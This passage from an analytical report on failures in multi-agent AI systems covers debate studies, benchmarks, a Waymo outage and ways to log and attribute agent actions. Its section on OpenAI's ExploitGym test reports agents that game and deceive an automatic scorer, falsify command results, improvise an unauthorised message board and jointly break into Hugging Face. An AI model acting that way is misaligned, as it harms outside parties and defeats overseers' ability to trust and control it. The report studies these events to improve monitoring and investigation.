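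Problems often began in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. Individual reasoning errors then became less common and errors of agreement more common. After agreeing too early, agents were more likely to ignore a tool's result or a later correction. Pitre and colleagues point out that this sequence does not prove the early agreement caused the later errors.

### Whether discussion helps

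Because Pitre and colleagues set out to study failures, their account makes debate look worse than their own figures do. They recorded how often the majority was right after the first round and how often it changed for better or worse by the end. Adding those figures up gives the following results for six sets of questions:

| Questions | Majority right after first round | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
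| Financial reports (FinQA) | 37% | 48% |
| Facts from several documents (HotpotQA) | 41% | 61% |
| Facts from several documents, harder (MuSiQue) | 21% | 36% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 54% | 66% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 7% | 63% |
| Ethical judgements (Ethics) | 71% | 62% |
| All six | 39% | 56% |

Debate improved the result in five of the six sets, though the medical questions account for much of the overall gain. It made the result worse in ethics, where the agents began with a correct majority in 71% of debates but lost it during debate in about one case in six. Agents who began in a correct minority failed to change the final answer in 29% of the ethics debates and succeeded in 2%.

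Persuasion may have mattered so much because no document or calculation could settle a dispute over an ethical question. In a plant, agents that disagree about a pressure can measure it again, but if they disagree about whether a bearing will last until Friday, they may have little evidence except one another's opinions.

In experiments by Pitre and colleagues, access to evidence had a much larger effect than how the group was organised. When agents could look up documents, the failure rate on questions that drew on several documents fell from 75% to 36%. Enlarging the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. A hierarchy made the group's answer swing back and forth less but did not make it right more often. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect.

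The result for group size is only weak evidence against the voting calculation, which predicts that seven independent voters will beat three. Agents in a debate read one another's answers, so their final errors are unlikely to be independent. The prediction also holds only if each agent is right more often than not, and the majority was wrong after the first round in 61% of these debates. When agents are wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

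Groups that ran on a single model had fewer communication failures but more failures to recover from an error than groups that mixed several models, which is a more direct hint of correlated failure. Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents with the same model coordinate easily but share blind spots, so none of them challenges a wrong assumption. That explanation is plausible, and it bears on the cold store, whose three agents all run on one vendor's model. But the comparison covers the kinds of failure that occurred, not how often two different models give the same wrong answer, which is the number an operator would need for the voting formula.

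Pitre and colleagues also trained a small statistical program to predict errors one round in advance, using only which agents disagreed, which changed their answers, and how confident each claimed to be. It did not read the messages. In a test on 304 debates, it flagged 69% of the cases of premature agreement, and 60% of its warnings were correct. An operator that cannot inspect its models could still use such a monitor, although the researchers measured only the accuracy of the warnings and not whether acting on them led to better answers. They also advise against trusting an agent's stated confidence, which rose over the rounds even when its answer was wrong.

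The models in these debates were small or fairly old by late 2026. They ranged from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, and the most recent were OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, from August 2025. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how current commercial models would do on the same questions. The tendency to settle too early on a shared answer may well persist in stronger models, but this experiment could not test that.

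A further limit, which matters more for machinery, is that Pitre and colleagues studied agents that exchange arguments about one question. They note that their results do not fully cover agents that affect one another through files, memory, tools or other outside state. The agents in the cold store had separate jobs and never discussed the compressors, so the scheduling agent could not have given in to a wrong majority or ignored a colleague's correction.

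### A drifting sensor in a simulated kiln

Experiments with physical tasks are much rarer. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, describes one by the research institute RISE, which built a simulated sawmill with a kiln for drying timber. A kiln has to hold the right temperature and humidity, because wood that dries too fast can crack. AI agents monitored the kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within fixed limits. During the test, the humidity sensor gradually became inaccurate. None of the models RISE tried identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm went off.

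Sensor drift is hard to detect because each reading looks plausible. A humidity reading that shifts slightly each hour looks like a real change in the air, unlike a sudden drop to zero. To detect the drift, an agent has to compare the reading with something else, such as a second sensor, the weight of the wood or the kiln's energy use.

If the simulator gave the agents nothing to compare, they could not have found the fault by reasoning, and the result is mainly about the information they received. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, seems to lean towards this view. He told Elektroniktidningen that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see, and only as dangerous as what they let it do. RISE is now working on ways to label industrial data with what a sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and the values that are reasonable for the process. For example, a reading of 50 degrees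 is normal in a kiln but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system. Such labels would help an agent notice an unreasonable value, but not necessarily a false value within the normal range.

The article leaves out several facts needed to judge how serious the failure was. It does not name the models or give the number of models or runs. It also does not report how an experienced kiln operator or a conventional drift detector did on the same data, so people may also miss what the agents missed. Because it is unclear whether the agents worked together, the test cannot count as evidence about multi-agent systems in particular.

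The test is part of OTTO, a project on connecting industrial control systems with modern IT systems. The matching entry in the Swedish innovation agency's register, Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), lists a grant of 11.8 million kronor for work from April 2026 to April 2029. The test therefore probably used models available in 2026, and the project has time to run fuller tests.

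Even with these gaps, the kiln illustrates a correlated failure that mixing models cannot prevent. Agents that read the same faulty sensor all start from the same false number. If the cold store's pressure sensor drifted downwards, the monitoring agent would pass on the low figure, the scheduling agent would find the pressure normal, and a vote among any number of agents would confirm that reading. The high-pressure cutout would still work because it has its own sensor.

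### Cooling equipment in recorded data

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, and the equipment it covers is more like the cold store's. It has 141 tasks about four chillers and two air-handling units that cool data centres. The team, who work mostly at IBM and are not the group behind the voting system, wrote the tasks with reliability engineers over 18 months. They drew on 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how components fail, and 4,200 maintenance orders spanning 11 years.

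Four specialised agents share the work. One retrieves sensor data, another links kinds of failure to the sensors that would reveal them, a third makes forecasts and looks for anomalies, and the last handles maintenance orders. Of the 141 tasks, 99 need only a single agent and 42 need several.

Researchers can use the benchmark to compare two ways of coordinating the agents. In one, a supervising agent calls on the specialists one at a time and uses each reply to decide what to do next. In the other, a planner divides the whole job in advance, a reviewer checks the plan, and a coordinating program carries it out, passing information between agents through a shared memory. The first arrangement can change course when a reply is unexpected, but only the second gives the operator a complete plan to read and approve before the work begins.

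The benchmark tests judgement as well as retrieval. In one task, a user asks how much energy Chiller 9 will use in a certain week. The records show a power reading of exactly zero for the days before, so the chiller was not running and the data cannot support a forecast. The agent should explain this. An agent that forecasts anyway has used every tool correctly but given a useless answer, and the next agent in a chain would have no reason to doubt the number.

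A language model marks the answers for completeness, correct retrieval of data and whether the agent verified its result. Patel, Zhou and colleagues compare its marks with those of people, which is sensible because a judge with the same weaknesses as the agents would pass their mistakes. They also report a separate set of 162 unpublished tasks, 42 of which come from a system in live use. A domain expert verified that more than 90% of the results in those 42 were correct. That rate is respectable for advice that an engineer will read before acting, but it would be far too low for commands that take effect at once.

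Public data for work of this kind are scarce. Patel, Zhou and colleagues examined a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found that only one included maintenance orders or other operational context. None connected sensor readings and their history to the actions that followed. This scarcity helps explain why so much research on groups of agents uses exam questions.

AssetOpsBench uses recorded data, which limits what it can show about control. The agents answer questions and draft maintenance orders, but the chillers' readings stay the same whatever the agents decide, so a wrong answer only lowers a score. One agent also cannot change the physical conditions that another relies on, so the failure in the cold store could not occur in the benchmark.

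A simulator like the one at RISE responds to commands, but only in the ways its builders programmed. A simulated cold store would show the clash between the two agents if it calculated how pressure depends on both the compressors and the open condensers. If it modelled the compressors and condensers separately, the same two agents could run in it for years without setting off an alarm.

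## Case reports: incidents and plants where many agents already act

Case reports can show what the operator noticed while a system was going wrong, how long the operator took to act, and whether its records were good enough to work out the rest afterwards. Experiments usually leave these questions aside. The most detailed report on a large group of agents covers a test that OpenAI ran in July 2026. A stoppage of Waymo's driverless taxis and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia involve other kinds of AI, but they also involve physical equipment, which OpenAI's agents did not control.

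### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, and switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability.

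*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board they had improvised inside a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

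No person told the agents to attack anyone. The trouble began with tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read the record of each run to check for cheating. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI did not run.

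### Warnings before and after the attack

The attack took place between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | An alert about a scan of the internal network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the software store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
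| July 4–5 | The store failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that it had an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover | Took the store offline, replaced it and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity by internal accounts | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
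| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service | Contacted Hugging Face and established the link |

The staff who investigated the June alert knew which test the agents belonged to and that the agents were using the store to communicate, but they did not judge this serious enough to stop the run. A week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders with the responsibility and authority to respond to incidents still did not know about the board or what the communication meant.

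Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June alert supports Axios' conclusion, because staff looked into it and decided to let the run continue.

In early July, OpenAI repaired the software store by removing a shared credential, blocking the functions that agents had abused and installing a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. Less than a day after the tests restarted, agents had set up another board. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some models, including the research model behind most of the attack, for improvising ways to communicate, a behavior that the repair did not address.

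Agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face early on July 11. OpenAI's next alert came more than eight days later and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner, through several security warnings that together revealed it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software used a language model to sort such warnings. On July 16, Hugging Face could describe what the intruder had done but did not know whose agents were involved or which model they ran on.

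Neither company could understand the incident from its own records, because Hugging Face had recorded only the effects and OpenAI only the source. They made the connection when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. Other operators may also learn what their agents have done only from someone the agents have harmed.

OpenAI has since expanded a system in which a model reads agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff to signs of misconduct. The company says this would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate comes from applying a monitor to an event its designers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one. An earlier alarm would have helped only if staff had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes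 that a serious alert is false.

### Reconstructing the attack

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from the message board and from transcripts, each recording one agent's actions, results and written reasoning. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion.

To check how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of the agents that had written about the attack were not in the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a broader set, using a simpler rule that included any agent in the test that had touched the board that week. In the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts,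 the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

Without that check, the investigators might have mistaken the smaller set for the whole incident, because a search for known symptoms can miss agents that helped in other ways. The random sample let them estimate what they had not seen. Any operator that keeps messages and action logs separately can do the same.

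Even the fuller set had gaps. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. Some activity had disappeared when an agent's computing environment reset. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they could not identify it. Most of the attack therefore died down before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, and a week before OpenAI knew about it.

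At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false results. Agents had found a way to run one command and make it look like another, apparently to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests that were easy to recognise, but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means that agents never altered a log after it was recorded. A logging system can work perfectly and still record a false result if an agent tampers with the result before it is logged.

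The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. One agent mistakenly left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that it misled them.

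Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Investigators recovered these actions from logs the agents had left on an outside computing service and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the processing of logs full of attack code. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and, by its own account, finished in hours what would usually take days. An operator that plans to investigate accidents with a vendor's model should check beforehand that the model can be used to process the evidence.

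### What the records settled, and what they did not

The records show the order of events clearly but leave the agents' motive open to dispute. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. Both had access to the agents' written reasoning. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would address the one OpenAI describes but might not have prevented an attack aimed at the scorer.

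The agents also did little to restrain one another. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, often after noting in their reasoning that it went beyond their task. One agent did talk another out of emailing an account's owner, arguing that this would be manipulative. But a search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried, so an operator can't assume that one of its agents will report the others. Most of the agents ran on the same model, so a larger group did not add independent judgement.

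It is unclear how far this carries over to agents in ordinary use. OpenAI points out that it was testing a research model without the instructions and safeguards its customers get. In its preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when they had the normal instructions and software. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards. Even if the figure is right, it may overstate the benefit for a connected group, because one agent's success can help all the others. A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, where hundreds of agents could use them.

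### Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco power cut

Vehicles can obstruct one another without exchanging messages. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

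A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes also asks a person at a remote centre to confirm that its plan is safe. *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. But during the power cut, many cars requested confirmation at about the same time, and traffic was held up because people couldn't answer the requests as fast as they arrived. The checks make sense for one car at one broken light. According to IoT Insider, Waymo had introduced them out of caution.

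Waymo's problem differed from OpenAI's because the cars themselves were sending requests for help to its staff. The company could see that something was wrong but could not respond fast enough. After deciding to clear the streets, it directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports.

Outsiders know less. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a January hearing at which a Waymo representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. He did say that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

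Waymo told the CPUC, the state commission that licenses its passenger service, that during the peak of the power cut its fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually continued by itself, so at most 63 stops ended with staff retrieving the vehicle.

These figures show how the stops ended, but not how long they lasted or what they blocked. A car that held up an ambulance for ten minutes and then drove away would be among the 96%. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 signals would not give a failure rate, because one car can stop several times and the two counts may cover different hours. The commission had at least defined a stoppage before the power cut, so Waymo could not choose its own definition afterwards.

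### How a fleet differs from agents that talk

Waymo's cars resemble the agents in the cold store. Each car's decision to wait was reasonable in isolation, but the cars shared the road and a limited number of people to respond to them, which caused the trouble. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some taxis were blocking other taxis. Clearing such a jam requires moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

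Stopping is usually cautious for a single car, but it becomes dangerous when enough cars stop at once. Koopman, an expert quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, said, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." San Francisco officials had already documented dozens of single stoppages by August 2023. Those cars got into difficulty at different times, whereas the power outage affected many cars together.

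OpenAI's agents also ended up acting alike, but they did so by exchanging messages. One agent's discovery spread over a message board, and hundreds of others dropped what they were doing to use it. Cutting off the board might have stopped this. Blocking communication would not have helped with Waymo's cars, because they all reacted to the same dark traffic lights without learning anything from one another.

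The remedies therefore differ. A fleet operator can hire more remote staff or reduce how many cars need help at the same time. Waymo chose to give its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can act more decisively at traffic lights without power. This should shorten the queue for remote help, but an error in the shared information could mislead many cars at once.

### The Fadhili gas plant

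Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, have introduced AI agents that help run the process at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies report a success, whereas the attack and the power cut became public because something went wrong.

These agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually favours the actions that score well. They do not use a language model. The companies say that the agents trained on a simulator before controlling the plant, took over in steps and left in place the existing interlocks, which stop equipment in dangerous conditions as the cold store's cutout does. They also report savings. All of these claims come from the organisations that built or bought the system.

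A controller of this kind usually receives a fixed set of measurements and adjusts a fixed set of values, so engineers can list everything it can change. Its internal calculations may still be hard to interpret, and it may encounter conditions that the simulator left out.

To confirm the savings, an independent engineer would have to compare the plant's consumption with the agents on and off, at similar gas flows and temperatures. Assessing safety would require knowing how many hours the agents were in control, how often staff took over from them, and how often an interlock acted. A year without accidents could mean that the agents behaved well, or that the interlocks and the staff caught their mistakes.

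### What disclosed cases leave out

These cases do not show how often such failures occur. Calculating a rate requires a count of comparable systems and the hours they ran, including those in which nothing happened. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board do not provide a rate for agents elsewhere, because most of them joined after others had built the board. The behaviour does not appear to have been unique. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents had reportedly done the same.

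Cases also come to light through the failures that are easiest to notice. OpenAI's alerts followed a network scan, an overloaded server and unusual account activity. Agents that exchanged a few messages a day might not have caused any of these. The investigation that followed was also narrow, because OpenAI and the investigators agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry into such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

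The organisation that runs a system also has much control over what others learn about it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although the investigators were free to say if they thought an important omission remained unexplained. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI announced its part in the attack only after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. A near miss inside a plant often has no outside victim to report it. If the cutout in the cold store stops the compressors and nobody is hurt, the owners may be the only people who hear of it.

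## Records: identifying agents, logging their actions and finding the faulty step

When the cutout stops the cold store's compressors and nobody is hurt, the plant's records may be the only evidence of what happened. They need to show which agents acted, in what order and on what information. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses three ways to produce this evidence: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

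An agent identifier is a label on a message or command showing that an agent sent it. It may also identify the particular agent. Chan and colleagues suggest linking it to an "agent card" that describes the underlying model and its test results, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. Recipients can then use the identifier to decide which requests to refuse. In the cold store, for example, the valve controllers could reject any command without the maintenance agent's identifier.

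Real-time monitoring checks agents' activity as it happens and flags or blocks whatever breaks a rule. Because the check must be immediate, it works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted tools. A monitor can also combine the activity of several agents to detect problems they cause together. For example, one agent moving data quickly may do no harm, but many doing it at once can overload a server. Unlike an activity log, which is a lasting record of an agent's inputs and outputs, a monitor doesn't have to store anything.

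Logging appears to be the most established of these measures. Software for building agents already recorded some actions in 2024, and Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, now requires a log of the full chain of agents' actions. Some large companies also use monitoring. Cloud providers were screening language-model traffic for abuse by 2024, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring of agents after the attack on Hugging Face.

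Agent identifiers are better developed within organisations than between them. According to Reid and colleagues, a company can already use mature standards to tie each of its agents to an account and an owner, but agent identity standards are among the remaining gaps. Identifiers also depend on the sender attaching them. An identifier would have helped Hugging Face trace the intruders only if OpenAI's software had attached it to all of the agents' traffic in a way the agents could not avoid.

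### What a log entry needs

A time and a short message are enough for many program logs but not for this purpose. The cold store's operator would need nine pieces of information about each action. For the valve closure at nine o'clock, they might be:

| Field | Entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | Maintenance agent, copy 1 | Separates copies that received different inputs |
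| Model and instruction versions | Model 4.2, instructions 17 | Allows a repeat under the same conditions |
| Accountable person | Head of maintenance | Identifies who answers for the agent's set-up |
| Task and parent task | Valve closure, part of repair 311 | Connects the action with what led to it |
| Inputs seen | Work order; one compressor running | Reveals what information the agent lacked |
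| Command or message sent | Close both valves at condenser 2 | Allows a comparison of order and effect |
| Authority relied on | Permitted while at most one compressor runs | Shows whether permission existed and still holds |
| Time | 09:00:04 | Puts several agents' actions in order |
| Measured response | Both valves closed at 09:00:21 | Reveals a valve that stuck after a correct command |

An agent may start copies of itself, so records need to show which instance acted. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers that distinguish between the copies. A vendor can also update a hosted model without changing its name, so the operator should record the most specific version the vendor discloses.

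Finding the agent that caused an outcome does not always reveal who authorised it. Reid and colleagues describe three ways to lose that connection: several agents share one account, an agent serves several people without a record of whose task it was doing, or the company never linked the agent to a responsible person. If all three cold-store agents used one account on the controllers, the controllers' log would not show which one had closed a valve. Giving each agent its own account and a named owner would fix this.

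The log should include the full input text that the harness gave the model, because an agent's own summary may not show what was missing. It should also include the model's written reasoning, although this is uncertain evidence of why the model acted as it did.

The authority field should name the rule or request the agent relied on. If the monitoring agent persuaded the maintenance agent to close a valve, this field would show an order from an agent with no right to give it. Reid and colleagues advise checking authority at every privileged action, not just at the start of a task, because permission may lapse partway through.

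### Joining entries from different agents

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for software records, represents each operation as a span, a record that includes the operation's start and end times. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of the whole trace and, unless it is the first, the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. When one agent calls another, its software sends the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span with the request, and the receiving software copies both into the new span. A program can later gather all the spans from one trace and arrange them as a tree, even if the agents ran on different computers.

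OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* apply this method to agents. They define spans for creating an agent, calling an agent, running a workflow and using a tool. In an example from the database company Greptime (2026), the span for creating an agent called "support-router" records the operation, the agent's name and the model's provider. Chan and colleagues warned that operators had no method for determining when one agent had created another. Such spans partly address this problem, but an agent that starts a helper outside the software that writes the spans will leave no such entry.

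Greptime also explains that version 1.41 of the conventions separates calls to a remote agent from calls to one in the same program. An operator that buys an agent as a service makes remote calls, so its tree will lack the steps between request and reply unless the supplier passes on the agent's spans.

OpenTelemetry published the agent conventions with the status "Development", so an operator should note which version its software follows. The conventions describe software operations, so the operator has to add its own fields for the accountable person, the authority and the equipment's response.

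### Six lines from the cold store

A shortened record of the pressure rise might look like this, without the versions and accountable people:

| Line | Time | Task | Source | Inputs | Command or message, and authority | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:04 | Repair 311 | Maintenance agent | One compressor running | Close valves at condenser 2; permitted while at most one compressor runs | Valves closed |
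| 2 | 10:59:50 | Report 940 | Monitoring agent | Pressure 11 bar | Report normal pressure to scheduling agent; standing instruction | Report delivered |
| 3 | 11:00:02 | Chilling 58 | Scheduling agent | Line 2; low electricity price | Plan early chilling; permitted when power is cheap | None |
| 4 | 11:00:05 | Chilling 58, parent line 3 | Scheduling agent | Line 2 | Start compressor 2; permitted at normal pressure | Running, 12 bar |
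| 5 | 11:00:35 | Chilling 58, parent line 3 | Scheduling agent | Line 2 | Start compressor 3; permitted at normal pressure | Running, 13 bar |
| 6 | 11:04:10 | None | High-pressure cutout | Own sensor, 16 bar | Stop all compressors; fixed limit | All stopped |

An investigator would start from the stop in line 6 and work backwards. Lines 4 and 5 show which agent started the extra compressors. Their parent, line 3, leads to the electricity price and the report of normal pressure. Every entry on this path is true, and the scheduling agent had permission for each command, so following the parent identifiers does not lead to a fault.

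They also do not lead to line 1, because the repair and the early chilling were separate tasks and neither started the other. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* include a conversation identifier that can join entries from separate calls, but it would not help here because the maintenance and scheduling agents never exchanged a message.

The commands are connected by the equipment they affect. If each entry also names the part of the plant it affects, the investigator can collect all recent commands that affected the condensers or compressors, including line 1. The maintenance agent had permission to close the valves only while at most one compressor was running. Line 4 broke that condition while the valves were still closed. This could happen because the inputs to line 4 included the pressure but not the position of the valves. The fault is that no rule required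 the scheduling agent to check the condensers before it started a compressor.

A program could make the same comparison as events happen. If it kept the condition from line 1 active until the valves reopened, it would raise an alarm at 11:00:05, about four minutes before the cutout acted. The program would need no information about the model's internal logic, but it could check only conditions that someone had written in a form it can read.

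### A recorder that agents cannot write to

An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to change the log stored there, or falsify a result before the log receives it, as some agents did in the OpenAI test. The operator should therefore record commands and sensor readings at a point the agents cannot access.

In the cold store, all the agents' commands could pass through one gateway to the controllers. A recorder at the gateway would copy each command as it arrived and read valve positions and pressures directly from the controllers. The agents would have no account on the recorder, and the operator could connect it through a device that lets data travel only towards the recorder. The recorder would timestamp every entry using its own clock, so investigators would not have to estimate times as they did for the Hugging Face attack.

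The harness would still have to supply the agents' inputs and messages, which don't pass through the gateway. The operator can then compare the two records. If the recorder has a valve command that is missing from the maintenance agent's log, either the log is incomplete or another program sent the command. If the agent's log says the valve is closed but the position switch shows it open, the valve may have stuck or the logged result may be false.

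A protected recorder can't correct a bad sensor's readings. In the RISE kiln test, it would have stored the inaccurate humidity readings unchanged. The cold store's recorder should also store readings from the cutout's own pressure sensor, so an investigator can see whether the two sensors disagree.

### What hash chaining can detect

A person with access to the recorder could still change its contents after an accident. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. Even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different hash, and for a well-designed function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a chained log, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

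hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its hash and H is the hash function.

If a manager changes the time in line 1 from 09:00 to 11:02, so that the valves appear to have closed after the compressors started, the hash stored with line 1 no longer matches the text. If the manager replaces that hash, the one for line 2 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting line 1 also leaves line 2 with a hash that doesn't match.

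The manager could get around this by recalculating all six hashes, which takes a fraction of a second, so someone outside the plant should hold recent hashes. For example, the recorder could send its latest hash to the plant's insurer every minute. The insurer would learn nothing about the plant from the hash, but could later detect a rewritten log because it would produce a different one. The insurer could also detect the removal of the last few lines, which would otherwise leave a shorter log with a valid chain. Only entries from the latest minute could still be changed undetected.

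Hash chaining can't reveal an event that never entered the log. If the recorder had been off when the valves closed, the log would begin with line 2 and every hash would still match. Regular test entries, such as one every second, would at least make the gap obvious. Hash chaining also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written.

### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output. The vendor first publishes a code, similar to a hash, that commits it to one set of weights. With each output, it supplies a proof that those weights produced the output from a stated input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the operator can check it without seeing the weights. A vendor could thus show that it had not replaced the model since the operator tested it.

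Entrepreneur Middle East's *What Happens When AI at Airports Fails?* promotes such proofs for ground vehicles and de-icing, relying mainly on claims by Inference Labs, which develops the technology. The article overstates what a proof establishes when it describes the result as "actual proof that the model made the right call". The operator of the cold store could receive a valid proof that the scheduling agent's model produced the command to start the compressors, even though the command was dangerous. The proof would also confirm which pressure reading the model received, but not that the reading was correct.

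The article also promises proof that each decision followed approved rules. Such proof would be useful if an agent might break the rules, but in the cold store every command followed them and the necessary rule was missing.

It is also an open question whether verification is fast enough for an operator to check each command from a language-model agent before it takes effect. Inference Labs splits models into parts to reduce the work of verification. The article mentions a model with 50 million parameters, but it gives no timings for one the size of the largest model in Pitre and colleagues' debates, which was 2,400 times as large. If an operator runs the model itself, it is simpler to compare a hash of the weights with that of the version it tested.

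### How well software finds the faulty step

Even a complete and authentic record isn't enough by itself to identify the cause. Reid and colleagues point out that attribution can fail because the record has gaps, the decisive step is hard to find, or no single step was decisive.

Most research on failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step that caused a bad outcome, deals with cases where that step is hard to spot. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these logs, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm and are at most ten steps long. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, and are up to 130 steps long. The tasks are general questions that may require searching the web or reading files.

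Zhang and colleagues look for the decisive error in each log. A mistake is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps adjusted. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

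The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same errors. It identified the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, when it read the whole log at once. It identified the right step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, but still in only 14.2% of cases, compared with an average of about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, its accuracy in identifying the step fell almost to zero.

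Across the Magentic-One failures as a whole, every method correctly identified the agent most often responsible. An operator with many failures to study could learn which agent to examine first, even if the method was often wrong about individual failures.

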